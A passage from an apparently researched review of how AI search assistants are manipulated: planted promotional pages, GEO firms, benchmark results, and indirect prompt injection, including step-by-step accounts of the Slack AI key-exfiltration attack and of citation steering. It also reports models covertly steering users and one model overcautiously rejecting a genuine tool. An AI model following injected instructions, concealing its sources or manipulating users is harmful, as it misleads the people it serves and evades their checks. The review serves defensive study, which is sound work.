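- **Deceptive promotion** hides who is behind the content, even if each statement in it is true.
- **Planted falsehood** invents the facts themselves, as with Apollo 9.

One borderline case is a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao, China, which bought a six-month package from a GEO firm. During that time, according to The Star, the company topped the list when people asked AI assistants to recommend boiler brands. GEO firms achieve this by using AI to write articles around the relevant search terms and posting them from thousands of accounts.

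The accounts are deceptive because they make one company's advertising look like the opinions of many people, even if the boilers are excellent and the articles accurate. The same articles on the manufacturer's own website would be ordinary marketing. Xie Yongjiang, a professor in Beijing, calls GEO a form of "stealth advertising" that may break China's existing law, which requires advertisements to be identifiable.

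Google also treats deception and manipulation as spam, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." Google added this clarification on May 15, 2026, but it creates no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

Such rules are hard to enforce by looking at a page. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. Both may add statistics, references and a confident tone.

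Pages can also mislead when every statement on them is accurate, so checking each statement isn't enough. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added entirely factual pages to the material that AI search agents could find. Each page answered a question similar but not identical to the agent's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3, because the agents sometimes answered the similar question instead.

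Firms still sell these services despite the bad publicity. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation published in June, found that CCTV's broadcast had made more people aware of them. Some firms now describe their work as improving how accurately AI models understand a brand. In Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an industry executive describes listed companies meeting with such firms before earnings releases to shape the answers investors will get from AI.

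### A controlled test

These incidents show that planted pages can work, but not how often. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured this in June 2026 with a test called SearchGEO. They put 44 questions to 13 models, with 11 questions each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers saved real Google results for each question.
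2. They invented a product, service or strategy for each question and prepared pages promoting it.
3. They put these pages in place of the top result, or the top three, in a list of ten. The model could then search again, and searches on other topics returned only real results.
4. An AI judge decided whether the model's final answer recommended the planted choice. A recommendation with a caveat still counted.

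The researchers repeated this for six kinds of manipulation, giving 264 cases per model. When they ran every question without the planted pages, no model recommended the planted choice in any of the 572 runs, so the pages caused the recommendations.

| Type of manipulation | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions addressed to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden text written as evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
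| A search preview that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three apparently independent sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked in this test, while false evidence often did. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to recognize and refuse instructions found in web pages. A made-up review only gives the model a reason to reach the conclusion its author wants, so there is no instruction to refuse.

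The choice of model mattered even more than the type of manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended none of the planted choices, GPT-5.4-mini recommended two (0.8%), and Gemini 3 Flash recommended 83 (31.4%). Smaller versions tended to do worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in 6.4%, so people using a cheaper version of an assistant may get less protection without knowing it.

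The most resistant models seemed to avoid being misled in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4-mini usually searched only once and appeared to rely on what it had learned in training. Relying on training works well against an invented brand, but it could make a model slow to recommend a good product that came out after its training.

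Planted pages misled models most often on questions about consumer technology and law, succeeding about 22% and 19% of the time on average. They succeeded less often on health and finance, at about 7% and 5%. Perhaps models answer more cautiously on those subjects, or have learned the standard advice better.

One weakness of SearchGEO is that GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models tested but also helped write the planted pages and judged the answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages, which changed at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's results. Claude also agreed with a sample of the judgments. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5.4-mini's low score is a result of these overlapping roles, though they covered only part of the data.

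### Three websites, one author

The two most successful types of manipulation used three planted pages, while the forged authority used one. To test whether the number of pages explained the difference, Chen and colleagues varied it for Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source supporting the product, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional source two or three times made almost no difference. Moving the planted pages lower in the results had no significant effect.

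Repeated copies of a planted page push just as many real pages out of the list as different planted pages do, but adding copies didn't mislead the model more often. This also rules out the explanation that the model was misled because it had fewer good pages to read.

The model apparently treated copies as one source and different websites as several. That is sensible when the websites are independent. If a reviewer, a newspaper and a forum user all recommend a product, their agreement is good evidence if each tried it separately, but not if one marketer wrote all three pages.

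A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a product is good, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an honest reviewer is three times as likely to praise a good product as a bad one. After *n* independent favorable reviews, the odds are:

odds = (1/9) × 3^*n*

Three favorable reviews raise the chance that the product is good from 10% to 75% if they are independent. If one honest reviewer posted the same opinion on three websites, the reader still sees three favorable pages but has only one review's worth of evidence, and the chance is 25%. If the seller wrote all three, the chance stays at 10%, because the seller would have praised the product whether or not it was good.

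Sources that cite one another have the same weakness, but it is easier to see. In SearchGEO, a page with apparent authority made a claim, a review cited that page, and a forum post cited both, so a careful reader could trace the claim back to the first page. Yet this type of manipulation was the most successful on average, and for the ten models not made by Google it worked at least as well as three pages that didn't mention one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need some sign of authority, as well as agreement between sources, before they recommend an unfamiliar product.

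Lian Yunbo, an AI specialist at a Chinese government research institute, compares planting misleading pages to giving a model a doctored reference room. He told Beijing Youth Daily that a model is more likely to present a claim as consensus if the claim is repeated often, neatly formatted and apparently drawn from many sources. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that carry out long searches, similarly reports that coordinated pages succeed more often than a single planted page when they appear in search after search. A single page often has little influence because these systems look up additional pages.

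Five links under a recommendation may therefore amount to one piece of evidence. Checking whether the pages support the recommendation won't reveal this, because all five do recommend the product. Judging the sources' suitability by the kind of website won't reveal it either if the planted pages imitate respectable kinds.

### How credible the manipulated answers looked

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini act as an auditor and rate how trustworthy each answer looked, from 0 to 1. The auditor saw only the question and the answer, and did not know whether any manipulation had occurred. Answers that recommended the planted choice averaged 0.393, while answers that resisted it averaged 0.788. The gap appeared for every model that recommended the planted choice at least once.

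The models that wrote the answers rated them higher than the auditor did. On the consumer technology questions, the only ones for which the researchers made this comparison, the auditor gave successfully manipulated answers an average of 0.297, while the models gave their own answers 0.609. When the manipulation had failed, the ratings were close, at 0.747 from the auditor and 0.796 from the models. The models therefore seemed to have particular trouble detecting flaws in an answer when planted pages had already misled them, rather than a general tendency to overrate their work.

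This gives companies some reason to have a second model review answers before users see them. But the auditor's only task was to check each answer for overconfidence and unsupported claims. No human readers took part, so a low score from the auditor doesn't mean that a person in a hurry would notice anything.

Counting only outright recommendations also misses some of the influence. On another scale from 0 to 1, the researchers measured how far each answer had moved toward the planted claim. Among failed attempts that used sources citing one another, 15% still moved the answer by at least 0.3, which is roughly the difference between leaving a product out and mentioning it neutrally as an option. Among failed attempts that used hidden text, about 2.5% did. Random variation between runs may account for some of these shifts, but it is unlikely to explain a rate as high as 15%.

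### Getting into the search results

SearchGEO assumed that the planted pages had already reached the top of the search results. A real manipulator has to get them there first, so the success rates don't estimate how often people see manipulated answers.

*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment on live products in which researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week. The researchers' attempts on other topics mostly failed. An invented term may be an easy case because no other pages compete with the planted ones.

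The hot dog story also shows that placement can be unpredictable. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published her own article naming herself champion, but the AI tool still named Germain. He told Scientific American that his BBC report about the experiment had probably helped him. The report repeated the claim to explain that it was false, and the repetition seems to have given his original page more weight.

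Google and ChatGPT have since stopped naming Germain as a champion, according to Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. When Gizmodo pressed further, Google's AI summary described the episode as misinformation. It linked to neither Germain's page nor his BBC report.

### Whether newer models do better

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in September 2026, including several released after those in SearchGEO. They gave each model 120 requests for product recommendations and a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which they added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The planted pages came in three versions. One asserted that a brand was good, another placed the same claim in a realistic guide or review, and the third added apparent corroboration such as ratings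 and certifications.

The table shows how often the model recommended an invented brand after coming across one. The second figure in each cell is the rate when the model's instructions warned it about fake content.

| Model | Bare claim | Realistic guide | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 17.2% | 38.6% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% / 33.3% | 47.6% / 49.2% | 46.8% / 42.9% |
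| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% / 10.9% | 32.3% / 24.2% | 35.9% / 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% / 18.8% | 37.7% / 30.6% | 43.8% / 37.5% |

These rates are far higher than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini in SearchGEO, but the studies aren't directly comparable because they used different questions, planted pages and rules for judging answers. Bi and colleagues asked only about products, one of the weakest areas in SearchGEO, and they counted faint praise such as "worth considering" as a recommendation.

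DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the only model that was run on both tests, so it allows a rough comparison. It averaged about 39% across the three versions here and about 39% across SearchGEO's three types of visible false evidence. The match could be a coincidence, but it is some reason to doubt that the new test is simply much harder. It is also a good reason not to treat a score of 0% on one test as proof that a company has solved the problem.

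Bi and colleagues tested two models with either repeated searching or one fixed set of results, and both made fewer bad recommendations when they could search repeatedly. Turning on step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate of bad recommendations from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Warning the model

The simplest defense is to tell a model to be careful. Chen and colleagues tried this on three models, using instructions based on guidance from OWASP, which publishes software security advice. They told each model to examine its sources, treat web content as possibly hostile, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The attacks' success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

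However, the warning did not protect Gemini 3 Flash from planted sources that cite one another. These attacks succeeded 65.9% of the time without the warning and 68.2% with it. This isn't very surprising, because someone who plants three pages can appear to meet a rule that requires two or three independent sources. The rule helps only if the model can tell whether the sources are independent.

Bi and colleagues found a related problem in tests of ten models. A warning raised the share of cases in which a model looked for and read new, genuine evidence about a suspicious brand from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for all three versions of the planted pages, so the more convincing pages didn't stop the models from checking. Yet with the warning, models recommended the invented brand in 28.6% of cases after a bare claim and 38.6% after apparent corroboration. The more convincing pages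 may have made the models less likely to change their assessment of the brand after checking, though very few cases allowed a direct test of this.

The surrounding software can also make a model easier to mislead. When Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, forged authority became less effective against two of them, but its success rate against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. So a company can't assume that a defense tested on one model will work on another.

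### The cost of too much suspicion

A model that rejected every page would avoid the planted ones but would be useless for search. In tests by Bi and colleagues, warnings made all ten models' answers slightly less useful and increased the text the models processed by about a quarter.

Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw. With only real search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any of ten cases. In eight of them it rejected OpenClaw itself, or the idea of an add-on for it, as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer every time. When the researchers planted three pages promoting an invented add-on, Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten and supplied the command to install it.

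Neither result would be easy to guess from the main test, where the two models scored 0.0% and 0.8%. The samples are small. Claude's excessive suspicion may be specific to OpenClaw, since it rejected none of the 11 other real tools the researchers asked about. GPT-5.4-mini's problem was broader, since it accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons across three systems.

False alarms matter a lot because most pages are not planted. Suppose 1% of the pages an assistant finds are planted, and a filter removes 90% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 pages, it would remove 90 planted pages and 990 honest ones.

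### Filtering out optimized pages

Li and colleagues designed a defense called GEO Defender, published in September 2026, that tries to be more selective. It deals with pages that someone has rewritten to appeal to AI models without adding false statements or hidden instructions. It has two parts:

- A small model reorders the search results before the assistant reads them. The researchers trained it to rank an original page, and other relevant pages, above the rewritten version of that page.
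- The assistant also receives a written list of lessons about judging sources. Another AI model compiled the list by comparing cases in which the defense had worked with cases in which it had failed.

For each test question, the researchers took ten ordinary pages and rewrote one using a known optimization method. Without a defense, five models used the rewritten page as a source in an average of 50.32% of their answers. With GEO Defender, the average fell to 6.20%. The defense also worked against four optimization methods that the researchers had left out of the training.

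With the defense, the models still used ordinary pages. Their use of these pages was 94.12% of its level when there was no rewritten page, compared with 87.80% without any defense. A plain warning was less effective both at reducing use of the rewritten page and at preserving use of ordinary pages. For GPT-5.5, it lowered use of the rewritten page only from 45.45% to 36.36%, while use of ordinary pages fell from 89.66% to 71.67%.

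These numbers measure something different from SearchGEO's, because an attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page, whether or not the answer was misleading. The system passed five of the ten pages to the assistant, so an average page would have reached it half the time without rewriting. So manipulation doesn't account for all of a 50% rate, and cutting the rate to 6% probably removes more than the advantage a page gained from being rewritten.

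The defense is based on how a page is written, not on who wrote it or why. Removing a page from the answer is reasonable if it belongs to a company posting from thousands of fake accounts. But a clinic that added statistics and references to an accurate page about vaccines could lose its place too.

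## When hidden instructions shape the answer and the citations do not show it

A language model can mistake text on a web page for an instruction because everything it reads arrives in the same context. It is trained to follow instructions, and an instruction on a web page can look just like one from the user. Ordinary software has less trouble with this because it usually keeps commands separate from data, so a word processor doesn't print a letter just because the letter contains the word "print."

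Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. They showed that Microsoft's Bing Chat could follow instructions on a web page that the person viewing it could not see. They also found that injected text could lead a model to misstate search results, look for evidence favoring the injected claim, or leave out some of its sources. These were demonstrations on 2023 systems, so they don't show how often such attacks would work.

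### How an instruction differs from a false claim

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a quiet hotel, and one page falsely claims that a hotel has soundproof rooms. The model may treat the claim as evidence, but it can compare it with reviews that complain about the noise.

Another page contains hidden instructions for the assistant to recommend the hotel and not mention the page. These instructions are not evidence that the hotel is quiet. They work only if the model treats them as coming from someone entitled to give them. Comparing more reviews won't necessarily help, because the model has to recognize that a web page has no authority over it.

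An instruction can also affect anything the model writes, including its links and citations, while a false claim like the soundproofing one mostly affects answers about that hotel. But the SearchGEO results suggest that models can learn to refuse such instructions.

### The Slack AI case

Slack AI answers questions using the messages in an organization's Slack workspace. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor published an attack on it, described in PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. It worked like this:

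1. An employee saved an API key, which works like a password for a software service, in a private channel that only they could read.
2. An attacker with an account in the same workspace created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions for the assistant there.
3. The employee asked Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieved both messages, because it also searches public channels that the user hasn't joined.
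4. The employee got a fake error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking on it would have sent the key to the attacker.

The answer's only citation pointed to the employee's own private channel. The attacker's message wasn't on the first page of search results either.

The citation was accurate in some ways, since the key in the link did come from the private channel. An employee who checked the citation would have found a message they had written themselves. But it left out the message whose instructions had made the answer dangerous. That message belongs in the earlier two-by-two table's cell for sources that shaped an answer but were not cited.

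The attacker's instructions didn't ask Slack AI to hide their source, so the omission apparently took no extra effort. In a second demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a colleague's messages and got a phishing link, but this time the citation pointed to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the citation behavior "fairly stochastic," meaning it seemed to vary by chance. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often the citation would have pointed to the attacker's channel.

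Slack at first saw no problem. On August 19, five days after PromptArmor reported the attack, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that any member of a workspace is supposed to be able to search its public channels. It added that the reference in one of PromptArmor's videos showed that the requested information was in a public channel. That video may have captured a different run from the published screenshots, but the reply suggests that even Slack's staff trusted a reference to show where an answer came from. The software developer Simon Willison thought the reply showed that Slack did not yet understand the problem (Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*).

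PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack announced a patch the next day. Slack's owner, Salesforce, said the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Slack did not directly confirm that the patch fixed the flaw PromptArmor had described, but its advisory mentioned a researcher's blog post from August 20.

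### Steering a citation on purpose

An attacker can also try to control which source the model cites. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) tested whether one malicious source could make a model give a wrong answer and credit it to a trustworthy source.

Guo replaced one of the three sources for each question with the malicious text. The other two still contained the evidence for the correct answer. For example, one question asked who starred in four particular films. The correct answer was Ryan Phillippe, but the attack was meant to make the model answer "Colin Farrell" and cite a genuine source that didn't support that answer.

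In one version of the attack, the malicious source contained instructions on what the model should answer and which source it should cite. The table shows the results for 100 questions.

| Model | Cited the chosen source, no attack | Cited it under attack | Gave the wrong answer under attack | Did both under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 3% | 27% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 35% | 29% | 13% |
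| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 87% | 39% | 32% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 79% | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 85% | 52% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 92% | 88% | 84% |

Without an attack, no model both gave the wrong answer and cited the chosen source more than 3% of the time. On a second set of questions, the attack had less effect on some models. It raised the rate only from 12% to 20% for Qwen3-4B, but from 7% to 80% for Gemma-4-E4B.

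Guo concludes that the models most inclined to cite are the most vulnerable. That fits Qwen2-VL-2B, which hardly ever cited anything. But Gemma-4-E4B was by far the most vulnerable, even though it cited the chosen source less often than either Qwen3 model when there was no attack. It also followed instructions most readily, which seems to matter at least as much as the inclination to cite.

The attack could also succeed without instructions. In another version, the malicious source contained a false account of the facts and a claim that the trusted source confirmed it. Gemma-4-E4B then gave the wrong answer and cited the trusted source 64% of the time. Instructing a model and persuading it can therefore be hard to tell apart.

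Guo tested small models that anyone can download, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and no commercial assistants. The results show that an attacker can redirect a model's citations, but not how often this would work on a current product.

A reader would also have a better chance of catching this attack than the one on Slack AI, because the cited source doesn't contain the wrong answer. Guo tried an automated check of whether the cited sources supported the answers. It rejected most of the misattributed citations, but it also rejected 59% of the citations in answers that nobody had attacked.

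Guo's defense removes each source in turn to find which one influenced the answer most. If the model cited a different source, the defense removes the most influential one and generates a new answer. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this cut the success rate of the attack with instructions from 13% to 3%, with false alarms on about 6% of the answers that had citations. On models whose ordinary citations often didn't match the most influential source, the defense worked much less well, and either caught none of the attacks or raised false alarms 28% to 45% of the time.

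### Whether citations can certify an answer

These cases suggest a general argument:

1. The model writes the citations.
2. Injected text can affect anything the model writes.
3. Therefore, injected text can affect the citations, and they cannot certify that an answer is free of injection.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it doesn't make citations worthless as evidence. How much they reveal depends on how often a successful injection leaves a trace in them:

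odds of injection after seeing clean citations = odds before × (share of injected answers with clean citations ÷ share of normal answers with clean citations)

Suppose injection has altered 1 in 10,000 answers, and half of those cite the attacker's page. Suppose also that the reader always recognizes such a page as suspicious, and that normal answers never have suspicious citations. If an answer's citations look clean, the chance that it was altered falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If the attacker can always keep their page out of the citations, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000. In both cases the reader is fairly safe, mainly because injection is rare.

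The first premise doesn't hold for every assistant. An application can list the retrieved passages before the model writes anything, as in Cloudflare's example, so text injected in them can't remove an entry from the list. If Slack AI had listed everything it retrieved, the list would have included the attacker's message.

Even with such a list, a reader might not notice one unfamiliar channel among 20 messages. The list may also leave out material that reached the model in other ways, such as through an earlier conversation or a file's title. If the model can search again, injected text could influence the new searches and fill the list with reputable pages that support the attacker's claims. Greshake and colleagues saw a model search for supporting evidence in this way, though they note that users' follow-up questions may have prompted those searches.

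An injection can influence citations even when a system matches sources to a finished answer. It can't directly control what the matching software cites if that software never reads the instructions, but it has already shaped the sentences the software matches to sources. If it made the model leave out a hotel's bad reviews, the software could still find good sources for every sentence that remained.

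### How often current models follow injected instructions

The second premise is about what injected text can do. How often it succeeds depends heavily on the model and the test.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, one of the broadest recent comparisons, tests AI agents on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacks are designed to make an agent steal data, install ransomware or do other serious harm. They succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5. The average across the first 21 models tested was 34.9%. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that the danger is real, but it reported low success rates for some leading models.

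Developers' own figures are often lower still. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, compared with 99.99% of direct ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection.

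Results for Claude Opus 5 varied by test. Attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios and succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In PromptArmor's test, the model failed 10.0% of the time.

The number of attempts also matters. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. In one coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

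If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have reached 79% after only eight attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.178)^8 ≈ 0.79

The real rate rose much more slowly, so some situations were probably much harder to attack than others. An attacker who keeps trying can still be far more likely to succeed than one who tries only once.

All these rates apply only when someone is attacking. They don't measure how likely a particular answer is to contain an injection, or how often the citations would reveal one. They do show that what the second premise describes is possible, but that the best current models usually prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

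### From the recommendation to the user's decision

Most injection tests measure only whether the assistant does what the attacker wanted. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured whether users, played by other AI models, then approved what the assistant recommended.

The October 2026 study examined proactive assistants, which suggest products or next steps without being asked each time. An assistant running on GPT-5 chose among three options for a user, such as competing software products. The seller of one option could add text to its listing, but couldn't see the user's private information or change the facts about any product. The added text contained instructions to focus on the seller's product, connect it to the user's needs, and offer help with using it.

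Wang and colleagues ran 144 tasks with each of six models playing the user, in three existing test environments for assistants. The table gives averages across those six models.

| Environment | Recommended, neutral text | Recommended, injected text | Approved, neutral text | Approved, injected text | Gain in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 42.9% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
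| TGL | 47.5% | 95.6% | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 36.0% | 73.5% | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The 77.4-point gain in PARE probably overstates the effect of manipulation. With neutral text, the assistant almost never connected the product to the user's needs when recommending it. The injected text contained instructions to do so, which would make even an honest recommendation more convincing. In ProPerSim, the assistant already used personal information in its recommendations, so the 33.7-point gain there is a better guide to what the seller's influence adds to personalized advice.

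A further test with GPT-5 playing the user supports this reading. Wang and colleagues showed the simulated user 43 pairs of proposals from PARE again. It accepted 55.8% of the proposals that promoted the product without connecting it to the user's needs, and making these about twice as long raised acceptance only to 60.5%. It accepted 90.7% of the proposals that correctly matched the product to the user's needs, and none that described the wrong configuration.

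The influence could also continue over a conversation. In 25 tasks with up to five exchanges each, the assistant tried to interest a simulated user in something like an event or an unpaid responsibility. The assistant actively supported the provider's goal in 23 tasks with the injected text, compared with 8 without it, and the user fully approved in 6 tasks instead of 2. The sample is small, and the users still refused most of the time.

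Wang and colleagues did not study citations, but their results show why checking facts might not reveal an injection. The seller's product can have every feature the assistant describes, and the user can need those features. But the user doesn't know that the seller influenced the choice of product.

Simulated users are useful for comparing two versions of a recommendation because researchers can keep their needs and preferences the same and change only the injected text. Approval rose with all six models in all three environments, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on any one model.

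We can infer much less about people from the size of the effect. In TGL with neutral text, the share of simulated users who approved the seller's product ranged from 1.4% when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user to 35.4% when Gemini 3 Pro did. With this much variation between models, none of these rates is a reliable estimate for real customers. Real customers may skim the proposal, dislike the brand, or put off the decision. They may also be easier to influence than a simulated user that checks every product against a list of requirements.

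Wang and colleagues also set out to study what happens once injected text takes effect, not how easily it gets past a model's defenses. Newer assistants may ignore the same text more often than GPT-5 did.

### How good citations could help a bad answer

An attacker may benefit from the accurate citations in the rest of an answer. In the earlier example of the two water heaters, correct energy figures from an independent laboratory could make a recommendation that really came from the manufacturer's page seem more credible. Accurate citations could do the same for a recommendation that came from an injected instruction.

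Li and Aral found that adding links slightly raised people's trust in an answer as a whole, and that one bad link among several barely lowered it. Readers may therefore treat links as a sign of the answer's general quality instead of judging each sentence separately. If so, accurate citations could make people more likely to accept an injected statement in the same answer, but none of the experiments described so far tested this.

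The effect could also go the other way. If every sentence except the recommendation has a citation, readers may notice that the recommendation lacks one. In the study by Kim and colleagues, some participants rejected answers because the answers gave no sources, though those answers had no citations at all. A direct test would give people the same injected recommendation with and without accurate citations on the surrounding sentences, then compare how many follow it.

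## Whether readers notice manipulation, and what could help them

No one seems to have published an experiment on people that varies both whether an answer has citations and whether a third party has manipulated it. Wang and colleagues traced a seller's influence through to the user's decision, but they simulated the users with AI models. The closest evidence from human participants comes from studies of assistants that researchers had set up to steer people and studies that changed only how citations looked.

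### The missing experiment

In a simple version, people would choose between two products, such as water heaters, after reading an assistant's answer. Half would get an honest recommendation of the better product. The other half would get a recommendation of the worse one, produced by a planted page or an injected instruction. Within each half, some people would see accurate citations for the products' features, and others would see the same text without citations.

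To measure discernment, researchers would need to compare how often people follow honest and manipulated recommendations. If citations made people 10 percentage points more likely to follow both kinds, discernment would stay the same, even though manipulation would succeed more often.

The main comparison is whether citations raise acceptance of manipulated recommendations by more or less than they raise acceptance of honest ones. With *n* people in each of the four groups, and about half of them accepting, the standard error of that comparison is:

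√(4 × 0.25/*n*) = 1/√*n*

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, a study needs a standard error of about 3.6 points. That takes around 780 people per group, or about 3,100 in all, which is fewer than Li and Aral recruited. Researchers could also add answers that cite the planted page itself and record who opens it.

### How much steering people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each pick a book to receive. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with an assistant running on one of five leading models.

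Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favored. The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
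| Assistant that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the assistant openly promoted books without labeling the promotion, only 22% of people reported any bias. Those who did usually named the right books, so the main difficulty was becoming suspicious. Hiding the intent made the promotion harder to detect but also less effective, so a manipulator who wants to stay hidden may have to give up some influence.

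However, many people may not have cared much which book they had picked, since only 30% to 39% kept it when the researchers offered them $1 instead.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) also found that people rarely point out manipulation. In the study, 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant whose messages included scripted flattery, brand favoritism and other manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged excessive agreement and flattery only 4% of the time, and followed the accompanying recommendations 77% of the time. Some may have noticed manipulation that they didn't flag.

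Some kinds of manipulation are easier to see next to a neutral answer, which readers don't have in everyday use. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative answer and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed apparent commercial bias, intrusions on privacy, and chatbots posing as authorities, but more often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for ordinary help.

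People can also change their minds without any obvious manipulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people talk with GPT-4o about everyday concerns such as loneliness or investing. The assistant had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none, depending on the group. Before and after the conversation, people rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

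Participants' ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average. Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations using prompts from earlier research on detecting manipulation. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs had moved, at just 0.14. A tool that finds manipulative language may therefore be a poor guide to whether anyone has been influenced.

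In all four studies, the researchers built the steering into the assistant or its messages, and none of the studies varied citations. Someone who plants a page has less control, because they can't plan the conversation or respond when the user objects. But the assistant itself isn't built to steer the user, so it may repeat the planted claim in its usual neutral tone, without the flattery or pressure that exposed some of the assistants in these studies.

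*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) examines cases in which an AI agent follows an injected instruction but its final response gives the user no sign of it. This depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards.

### Warnings during the conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a display that points out manipulation as it happens. Their 488 participants asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about money toward risky choices. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, they saw a tag on every manipulative reply, which they could open to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic, and the aim it might serve.

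People's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 toward the assistant's aim when they saw the display of warnings, compared with 15.3 points when they didn't. Those who saw the warnings also rated the advice as more biased, at 5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30.

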